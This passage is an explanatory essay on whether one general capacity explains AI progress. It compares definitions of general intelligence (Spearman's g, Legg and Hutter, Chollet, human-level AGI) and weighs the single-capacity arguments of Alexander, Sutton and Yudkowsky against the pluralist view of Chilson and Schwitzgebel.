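# Does general intelligence explain the growth of AI capabilities?

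## What it would mean for general intelligence to explain AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as the models behind ChatGPT answer science questions, write computer programs, solve mathematical problems and draft office documents. Each new generation has tended to do better at most of these tasks at the same time. For example, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), on ten cognitive abilities worth up to ten points each. Scores rose on seven of the ten, including mathematics (from 4 to 10), reading and writing (from 6 to 10) and reasoning about unfamiliar problems (from 0 to 7). Scores for speed and the retrieval of stored knowledge stayed the same, as did the score for storing new long-term memories, which was zero for both models.

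There are two broad ways to explain AI progress. On the single-capacity view, AI systems are improving across tasks because one general capacity, usually called general intelligence, is rising in them. The task-and-goal view holds that there is no such capacity behind the gains, and that particular tasks and goals are the best way to explain and track progress. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, even denies that general intelligence exists in humans or machines. How far the two views conflict depends on the meaning of "general intelligence", which writers on AI use in at least four senses.

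Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a large mathematical function, with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. To write, it picks a next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the numbers in stages. During pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, which might record whether a program passes its tests. The training procedure then makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Pretraining covers every subject in the text at once, while reinforcement learning targets tasks that developers choose, so either could cause scores to rise together.

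Researchers mostly test what a finished model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are cheap to repeat and the same for everyone. He also warns that people who optimise for one score take shortcuts on whatever it doesn't measure.

### Four meanings of general intelligence

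The oldest meaning of general intelligence is a statistic about people. The psychologist Charles Spearman compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical notes apart. He used correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two rankings agree. The correlations in his table in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) are all positive, from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between music and telling notes apart. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman inferred that dissimilar subjects correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His wording leaves open whether the common element is one thing or several.

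His successors estimate that element by factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated scores. The dimension that accounts for the largest share of the variation is the general factor, called g in human testing. *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (Serpico and Frixione, 2018) reports that g accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the general factor's share at 75% for 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Both figures describe variation within a group, and g is not defined for a single person or machine with no others to compare it with.

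Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to a human, a dog or a chess program without reference to any population. They went through psychologists' definitions and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they wrote that as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

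- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes in everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment. After each action it sends back an observation and a reward. A game, a puzzle or a job can take this form, and the goal lies in what the environment rewards.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so this number lies between 0 and 1.
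- $E$ is the set of all environments that meet this condition and follow rules, possibly with an element of chance, that a computer could calculate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of the weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

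Simpler environments get far more weight. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth, so success in one ten-bit environment counts as much as success in about a thousand twenty-bit ones. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them.

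Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does badly on this measure. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess carries little weight, and outside chess the machine gets almost no reward. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random one time in ten. The crude learner scores higher because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter do not say where a human would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can measure a score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a testable approximation and concede that building one is not straightforward.

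Chollet argues against inferring a system's intelligence from its performance alone. A person who plays chess well had to learn chess, so good play is evidence that the person can learn other things too. It isn't evidence of this for a chess program, because the program's makers may have built the skill in. He argues that developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance, with more credit where the new situations differ more from the practised ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

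His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" that it produces. In one of his examples the procedure that builds and trains a neural network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. On that reading most benchmark tables rank skill programs. A new model may beat the old one because its developers found a better way of learning or because they fed the same procedure more data, and the score alone does not say which. (A model that picks up a new rule from a few examples in its instructions blurs the line, since part of the learning then happens during the test.)

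Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale for all possible agents. He holds that efficiency must be measured over a stated range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can sensibly assess. His own test, the ARC puzzles, relies on knowledge that he takes to be innate in people, such as the notion of an object. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tying the concept of intelligence so closely to abstract puzzles is risky, because the test may measure little more than aptitude for that class of puzzle.

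Companies more often mean human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels from "No AI" through "Emerging" to "Superhuman", but they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master to count as general. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses. They score systems against a well-educated adult, who would get 100%. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. They weight the ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth, and different weights would give different totals.

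These meanings can give different answers about the same system. Suppose developers train a system, call it Clerk, on a vast archive of solved exam questions, legal files, spreadsheets and program code, and then permanently stop training it. Clerk now matches a competent professional at nearly everything people do at a desk, but it can't learn a simple game that gives a reward only when the player switches from one of two buttons to the other. By the human-level standard, Clerk is generally intelligent, or close to it. By Chollet's, it is not, because its skill came from the archive. Legg and Hutter's sum would probably also give it a low score, because Clerk fails in simple environments, which carry the largest weights. A small program that only remembers its last two moves could score higher. Clerk's g can't be assessed until somebody tests it alongside other systems, and the result would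 depend on which systems they chose.

### How broad and how hard

All four are also ambiguous because "more intelligent" can mean that a system succeeds at more kinds of task or that it succeeds at harder ones. Generality here means how evenly a system's success is spread over different kinds of task, not how hard the tasks are.

Systems with different abilities can have the same average score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of problem, and each kind is spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. A system that solves every problem up to difficulty 2.5 and nothing harder solves a quarter of the problems. So does a system that solves every problem of one kind and none of the other three.

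A graph with difficulty on the horizontal axis and the share of problems solved on the vertical can distinguish the broad system from the specialist. The area under the line, $A$, measures how much a system can do overall, and it is 2.5 for both. The average difficulty of the problems a system solves, $H$, is 1.25 for the broad system and 5 for the specialist. The quantity $\sqrt{A(2H - A)}$ then measures how far a system's successes depart from the ideal of solving every problem up to some difficulty and none above it. It is 0 for the broad system and about 4.3 for the specialist. Generality is the reciprocal, so it is infinite for the broad system and about 0.23 for the specialist. The calculation needs no list of subject areas, because a specialist can be identified by its failures on easy problems. It does need a difficulty scale that holds across kinds of problem, and the result can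 be no better than that scale.

The distinction affects how to interpret the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, the total rose by 30 points, 17 of which came from three abilities on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Two of these, vision and hearing, accounted for 10 of the 17 points, and a system that cannot process sound will score zero on hearing however well it reasons. Part of the progress was therefore an increase in breadth, while the gain in mathematics, from 4 points to 10, improved an ability that GPT-4 already had.

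### Summary, prediction and cause

Even with an agreed definition, the claim that general intelligence explains AI progress can be stronger or weaker. The weakest version is that a single number summarises a set of scores. It does this well if someone who knows only that number can reconstruct the separate scores with small errors.

Prediction is a harder test, because the number must also be informative about tasks that were not used to calculate it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method for predicting AI performance. The method rates how much of each of several abilities a problem demands, estimates a system's level on each ability, and uses the demand ratings to forecast success on individual problems, including ones from new tasks and benchmarks. The paper reports high predictive power. The method gives each system a capability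 profile with a separate level for each ability, so good forecasts do not require reducing those abilities to one number.

In the most demanding sense, general intelligence explains AI progress only if it causes that progress. AI systems would need to have some property that developers can increase, and increasing it would have to improve performance on many tasks, including ones nobody was targeting. Correlated scores cannot establish this, because many separate causes can also change together.

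Physical fitness shows how a concept can summarise and predict without being a cause. *Differences in Adolescent Physical Fitness* defines it as a set of components, including strength, flexibility and motor control, though we speak of it as one thing. A single factor can still summarise several of these components, but how general it looks depends heavily on which measures are included. In *Evaluation of Latent Models Assessing Physical Fitness and the Healthy Eating Index*, one factor fits treadmill speed, maximal oxygen uptake, curl-ups and push-ups, partly because the researchers first dropped flexibility, which did not correlate with the rest. In *Body mass index and physical fitness in university students*, however, flexibility correlates with a composite fitness index at about 0.47, more strongly than muscular endurance does.

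Measures of fitness also predict one another, some much better than others. In the study of latent models, treadmill speed and oxygen uptake correlate at 0.85, so either one accounts for about 72% of the variation in the other. Treadmill speed and push-ups correlate at 0.36, so either accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. Someone who knew only the treadmill speeds would predict push-ups only slightly better than chance.

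A coach cannot raise "fitness" by training any single thing. *Genetic Regulation of Physical Fitness in Children* compared 198 pairs of Portuguese twins on 15 tests. Twin studies can separate the influence of genes from that of experiences particular to one child, such as a sport that only one twin plays. The correlations between these individual influences were mostly negligible, so whatever improved a child's result on one test tended not to affect the others. This result is only suggestive, because measurement error is counted among the individual influences and lowers their correlations, and because the study did not assign anyone to a training programme. The tests did share some genetic influences. About two thirds of the genetic correlations between tests lay between 0.2 and 0.6, which means that the paired tests shared 4% to 36% of their genetic variation. That looks like a number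 of partly shared causes, which overlap enough to make a composite score useful but too little for a coach to improve all the abilities at once by raising fitness itself.

Serpico and Frixione make the same distinction about g. It is widely accepted as an index of the correlations between human test scores, but its status as a mechanism in the brain is disputed, and they think it unsafe to treat general intelligence as a real biological entity. The other definitions also differ in how well they could identify a cause of AI progress. Legg and Hutter explicitly regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so saying that a model collects more reward because its universal intelligence rose only restates the gain. The human-level standard has the same limitation. Chollet comes closer to naming a cause, since he treats skill as the output of intelligence, and a more efficient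 learner would get more skill out of the same data. But crediting a gain to that efficiency requires holding prior knowledge and training data fixed, which developers who want the best possible model have little reason to do.

The single-capacity view requires that a single capacity cause the gains in benchmark scores. A defender of the task-and-goal view can accept that one number summarises the scores, and even that it can be used to forecast results on the next benchmark, but still hold that the number is a sum of many separate gains.

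## The case that one general capacity is rising

The blogger Scott Alexander sets out the single-capacity view step by step in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He is answering the charge that anyone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly must be a Platonist about intelligence, someone who thinks it exists as an abstraction in its own right. Alexander replies that this expectation only requires intelligence to exist in the way that strength does.

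Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means, among other things, that he could lift more, grip harder and beat her at boxing and wrestling. We use one word for all these claims because they are nearly always true or false together. When they aren't, as with Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, the question of who is stronger may have no answer. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, we ought to stop using the word.

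Alexander thinks "intelligence" is a useful concept in the same way. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, at 0.76. Species can also be roughly ranked, except on specialised instincts such as navigation in birds. Chimpanzees outdo cows and cows outdo frogs at a wide range of tasks, which he attributes mostly to their having more neurons. GPT-4 also does better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT.

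These comparisons work best between things that are far apart. Einstein beats a toddler at any intellectual task one would think to set, but Alexander doubts that we can say whether Einstein or Beethoven was smarter. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects that without a linear ordering, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. Still, a rough ordering is enough to put GPT-4 above GPT-2, and the single-capacity view is supposed to explain changes of that kind.

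A more serious problem is that strength has many causes. Alexander lists youth, testosterone and athletes' training of the whole body, among others. For human intellect he lists schooling, nutrition, practice at taking tests and brain size. A company that works on mathematics, writing and programming in the same year resembles an athlete who trains both arms and legs. Its models' scores would rise together even if the skills shared no underlying capacity, so Alexander has so far defended "intelligence" only as a useful word.

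### General methods and general systems

Alexander's causal explanation starts from his view that brains and modern AI systems are both large networks that can learn almost anything. Making a network bigger, arranging its parts better and training it on more data all tend to improve performance on a very wide variety of tasks. Developers can do each of these without having any particular task in mind.

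According to Alexander, serious people in the 2000s and 2010s expected progress in AI to come from linguists who wrote their knowledge of language into programs, and from neuroscientists who worked out algorithms for robot vision. To them, hoping for "intelligence" in general was like thinking that a car is made of horsepower and needs no pistons. OpenAI tried larger models and more data anyway. Alexander believes that it used no insights from linguistics, yet its models learned to use language almost perfectly.

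The computer scientist Rich Sutton had already drawn a moral from earlier episodes of this kind. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper. His cases are:

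- **Chess.** Deep Blue's victory in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition that programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
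- **Vision.** Researchers used to program computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for, although Sutton notes that they keep a little built-in structure.

But a general method can produce a machine as narrow as Deep Blue, which couldn't play checkers. One could accept the bitter lesson and conclude only that developers should apply the same recipe to each task separately. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks for what range of problems the lesson holds. Chess and Go have an exact score, and researchers can collect recordings and photographs in huge numbers. We can't tell from Sutton's cases how well the recipe works where there is neither a clear score nor a large supply of examples.

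Language models are better evidence for the single-capacity view than any of Sutton's cases, because both the method and the finished system are broad. Developers used to build separate programs for translating, summarizing and answering questions. Now one network does all three. It has one architecture (the layout of its calculations) and one pretraining objective, which is to predict text. The text contains French sentences followed by English versions, questions followed by answers, and sums followed by totals, so a model can reduce its prediction errors by getting better at translating, answering and adding, although nobody has set it those tasks.

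According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, but by early 2023 the best could answer questions fluently and had more general knowledge than any living person. The models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, but later models outscored experts with doctorates.

The models of early 2023 combined unrivalled general knowledge with near-random answers on hard science questions. A single rising capacity could produce this pattern, because a steadily improving system scores at chance on a sufficiently hard multiple-choice test for a long time before its score climbs. Two separate capacities that rose at different times could also produce it.

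The main objection to the argument from language models is that, if the training text contains examples of every task, a larger model may just learn many separate skills from different kinds of passage. Reinforcement learning strengthens the objection because developers choose the tasks the model is trained on. Defenders of the single-capacity view can answer that all these skills have to fit into one network, and that the most efficient way to fit them in is to share mechanisms between them.

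### Memorised routes and maps

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain how shared machinery might work. They imagine that Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns to the hardware store, then to the grocery store, then to her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps design streets for another town. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that some kinds of learning give a mind "gears" that it can reuse in many situations.

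There are 380 one-way trips between 20 places, so Alice would have to memorise 380 routes to make them all. A twenty-first place would add 40 routes for Alice but only one mark to Beth's map. A language model has far more kinds of text to predict than Alice has errands, and only a limited set of adjustable numbers to do it with, which is a reason to expect map-like learning in language models. To find out whether it occurs, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in another.

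The example is also compatible with the opposing view, that a mind has many narrow abilities rather than one general capacity. Beth's map helps with driving and perhaps with town planning, but it won't help her write a sonnet. A mind might contain hundreds of such maps, each useful for a few tasks, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write of gears in the plural. They would probably answer that Beth's real advantage is how she learns, since someone who can map towns can also map circuits or family trees. They advise judging a system's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

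Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with games. Deep Blue's method didn't lead to a program that mastered Go. AlphaGo did master it, using algorithms that also produced record-breaking chess and excellent play on Atari video games. In this case, the learning procedure carried over from game to game, but the skill had to be learned afresh each time. In Chollet's terms, the generality belonged to the intelligent system, not the skill program. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own test, then, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence of greater generality. They also concede that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

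### Whether anything can be general

Chollet once went further and denied that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky quotes him at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving procedure can beat random chance across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence only makes sense relative to a specific problem.

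Yudkowsky answers with the problem of predicting coin flips. One rule might always give heads a probability of 0.73. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips so far:

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of heads seen so far and $N$ the number of tails. Before any flips, the rule gives one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. No rule beats the fixed one if the coin comes up heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule does almost as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time.

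People are more general than Laplace's rule. If a coin keeps repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads at every flip, while a person sees the pattern and soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Solomonoff induction is at the top of Yudkowsky's ordering. It is an ideal method that gives some weight to every sequence a computer could generate and more to those with short programs, much as Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments. It would find any pattern that a short enough program could produce, but it can't be run in practice.

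None of these methods can beat even odds on a fair coin, where every sequence is equally likely, which is the kind of case the theorem averages over. But the real world is full of regularities, and some methods pick up many more of them than others. I think the theorem therefore fails as an objection.

It still makes generality relative to a world with regularities, which is close to Chollet's later position that one must state the range of tasks being measured.

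Yudkowsky's own definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", includes that kind of breadth. He first proposed it on the blog Overcoming Bias, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) explains it in three steps. Optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steered the chessboard towards positions in which it had won. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, which build only hives, and beavers, which build only dams, whereas a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes people from natural selection, which produced both the bee and the beaver but needed vast numbers of trials.

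The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias that one can't measure intelligence by simply dividing results by resources. Output on any task depends on many inputs, and the hard part is to combine different tasks into one measure of output, combine different inputs into one measure of resources, and then say which input is the intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's approach also has problems. Economists can add up unlike things because markets price them, but there may be no price for a new hypothesis, and an intelligent system often skips the intermediate steps that an economist would measure. This is a fair point about economics, but it doesn't supply the missing measure. By 2013 Yudkowsky allowed that his definition of intelligence might not suit the study of rapid AI progress, because it does not correspond very directly to most things we can observe.

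### The argument from human evolution

People fly faster than the peregrine falcon and dive deeper than the sperm whale. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so natural selection can't have given us an instinct for building aircraft or submarines. It also didn't prepare us separately for farming, physics and spaceflight. The abilities behind these achievements must have evolved for other purposes and turned out to work much more widely.

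The relevant comparison is between species. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky likens humans to cars of the same make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments. If he is right, the general factor in human test scores is only indirect evidence for the capacity he means, because that factor describes differences between people, and nearly everyone has this capacity.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), however, argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations, not from innate brainpower. They point out that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had several independent inventors, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. They also cite a study of American patents between 1880 and 1940, in which people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in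 more diverse counties. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers on tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, cause and effect, and quantity, while humans stand out most in social learning.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample to the view that skill always requires accumulated culture is AlphaGo Zero. Human Go masters depend on centuries of recorded games and on stronger teachers. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and surpassed all of them after three days of playing against itself. But every game of Go ends with a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A system trying to rediscover medicine by practising against itself would get no such clear results. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well, though he accepts that someone might argue for one.

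Another reply is that culture is of no use to an animal that can't absorb it, so the capacity to learn anything from anyone is a general capacity. Henrich disputes part of this, and told Harvard Magazine (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, 2023) that our cultural capacities are a specialised product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence. But an ability that evolved only to learn from others can help with every subject others know about. Human learning is still very broad on the cultural account, which mainly changes what we should credit for its results.

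The cultural objection is stronger when the question is why capabilities grow. Yudkowsky himself notes that people gained the benefits of agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Human capabilities grew enormously over that period, mostly through the accumulation of knowledge. The evolutionary argument may therefore show that people have a general capacity, but not that a rise in this capacity explains their recent progress. The same could be true of AI, since a new model may be better only because it has learned more of what people have written.

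In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over how far the human case applies to AI. Ngo said that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap and would not recur when developers trained AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages that human evolution lacked. For example, human brains can't merge or expand, while developers may be able to run more and more of an AI system. He also expected AI to have its own sudden thresholds, even if they differed from those in human history.

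### What the single-capacity view predicts

If one general capacity is rising, training in one domain should improve performance in others, an effect called broad transfer. A model trained further on mathematics should get somewhat better at law or medicine, at least where those subjects require similar reasoning. New models should improve on tasks that nobody trained them for, including tasks invented after their training ended. A serious weakness should not last long in a system that is otherwise improving, because the growth that raises its other abilities should raise the weak one too.

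These expectations are general and allow for exceptions on some tasks. Alexander doubts that a very large and well-trained system would beat humans in every way, since humans don't beat chimpanzees in every way. But the view would lose most of its content if it allowed any pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky thought it would be "quite weird" if, for a long time, AI systems could converse like people and run their own companies but were still not much good at science.

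Yudkowsky did not treat the language models of the time as proof of his position. He granted that GPT-3, released in 2020, was some evidence that developers could get far by making such models larger, but he thought the model had breadth without depth and was nowhere near doing science. Ngo found it plausible that GPT-4 would say more sensible things about advanced science than a person of very low ability could. Yudkowsky replied that even a model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor might only be repeating arguments it had read. Later scores on science questions support Ngo's guess about what models could say, but an exam with known answers can't show whether a model could have discovered those answers.

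The most informative cases are therefore weaknesses that disappear. Suppose a model is bad at planning train journeys and the next model is good at it. If the improvement came only after the developers collected thousands of worked timetables, the task-and-goal view is enough to explain it. If they added nothing about journeys or timetables, some more general improvement must have caused it.

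## The case for tracking tasks and goals instead

Defenders of the task-and-goal view give two reasons for doubting that general intelligence explains AI progress. Some argue that there are many distinct abilities, so progress can't be the growth of a single quantity. Others argue that the power to reach goals lies largely in tools and societies, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside one mind or model. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

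### One score from many abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue for a plural view of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they say that reducing this range to a single number requires arbitrary choices.

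To give a system an intelligence score, somebody has to sort mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure the system on all of them and pick a rule for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine that a Model X built this way gives some system an intelligence of 3.56. They think there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

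Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in scheduling, while system B scores 60 in both.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 |
| 60% mathematics, 40% scheduling | 66 | 60 |
| 40% mathematics, 60% scheduling | 54 | 60 |
| Equal weights on algebra, geometry and scheduling | 70 | 60 |
| Square root of the two scores multiplied together | 52 | 60 |

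Defensible scoring rules can rank A and B differently. If $w$ is the weight on mathematics, A's total is $30 + 60w$ and B's is always 60, so A leads whenever mathematics gets more than half the weight. Splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry also puts A ahead, even if A scores 90 and B scores 60 on both halves, because mathematics then counts twice. Multiplying the scores puts B ahead, because a very low score on one task lowers the whole result.

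Taking people as the standard, as most definitions of AGI do, is one way to set the weights, but it isn't neutral. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human abilities are a peculiar selection. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Entering a self-driving car in a chess tournament and concluding that it lacks general intelligence would be about as fair as a dolphin faulting us for our poor echolocation. The human standard may still be the useful one for people who want AI to do human work.

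If a single capacity caused success at many tasks, much of the difficulty would disappear, because researchers could weight each task by how much it depended on that capacity, as factor analysis tries to do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists even in people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that humans are predisposed to a number of specific intellectual operations, and they see no clear reason to group picking out objects in a cluttered room with solving verbal puzzles. Gardner's view is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations that Spearman found between school subjects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also attribute the drawbacks of a single scale to weak correlations between abilities. If systems that did well in mathematics nearly always did well in scheduling too, pairs like A and B would be rare and the choice of weights would hardly matter.

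### Weights hidden in a programming language

Legg and Hutter's weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Each environment's weight depends only on $K$, the length of the shortest program that describes it, but that length varies with the language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a programmer could describe chess in a few bits, and chess would then carry a great deal of weight.

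In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This does little harm to a method that only predicts sequences, because it adds a limited number of errors. An intelligence score can change much more, since a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

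Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how badly an unlucky choice of machine can distort a measure that Hutter had helped to invent. In one of their example environments, an agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Some machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On those machines, every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, regardless of how well they do in other environments.

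A more elaborate environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen rule, and cuts off all reward the first time the agent breaks it. With enough weight on that environment, an agent can get close to the maximum score by following any rule that a computer can follow, even "do nothing", as Leike and Hutter point out. They also show that AIXI, an ideal agent that by definition gets the top score on its own machine, can score close to the bottom on another.

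Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would pick one to test real systems. But researchers have no agreed definition of a natural machine. One attempt to rank machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others turned out to have no mathematical solution. Even on a sensible machine, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, the formula favours simple environments so strongly that environments with descriptions longer than 100 bits hardly affect the score. Anyone using Legg and Hutter's formula therefore still chooses the weights by choosing a machine, which makes the choice harder to notice.

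### When the new model is better at everything

Defenders of a single scale can reply that developers mostly compare a new model with an older one, and that the new one is often better at every task. Suppose A's successor, C, scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in scheduling. If mathematics has weight $w$ and scheduling has weight $1-w$, C leads A by $5w + 10(1-w)$, which is positive for every $w$ from 0 to 1. C also wins if the scores are multiplied. When one system beats another at every task, every positive weighting ranks the better system first, so nobody has to defend a particular weighting.

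The reply applies to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so any positive weights put it ahead. The size of its lead depends on the weights, ranging from almost nothing when nearly all the weight is on speed to nearly 70 points out of 100 when nearly all of it is on reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

We can't tell from this kind of dominance whether C is more intelligent than B, which is still better at scheduling. A new model also stops dominating the old one if it is worse at even one task, which becomes more likely as the list of tasks grows. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Their proof takes a situation in which the two agents act differently, then builds an environment that leads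 to that situation and afterwards rewards only the supposedly inferior agent. So one model can dominate another only on a limited range of tasks, which somebody has to choose.

Within such a range, the reply rescues the ranking but not the explanation, since separate teams could have raised C's two scores separately.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to keep having lopsided abilities like A's. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that its behaviour or the mechanisms behind it resemble ours. AI is strange in both ways, since its architecture differs from a brain's and it did not evolve to find food or mates. They therefore expect it to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

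Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that learns to label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that classifiers never learn the real categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

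If this is right, we can't judge a system's overall ability from one bizarre mistake or a high score on an IQ test. Skill at the puzzles in such a test may go along with wider abilities in people, but that doesn't mean the same is true of AI. Waiting for a human-like machine would also be a poor way to prepare for a superhuman one. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that AI could surpass us at many things without ever having resembled us.

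Supporters of the idea of strange intelligence can use it to explain away any result, by attributing successes to intelligence and failures to strangeness. The idea becomes testable when it is about change over time. If AI is strange in this sense, odd weaknesses should persist in systems that are otherwise improving, rather than fade as they should if intelligence is a single capacity.

### LeCun and Hassabis

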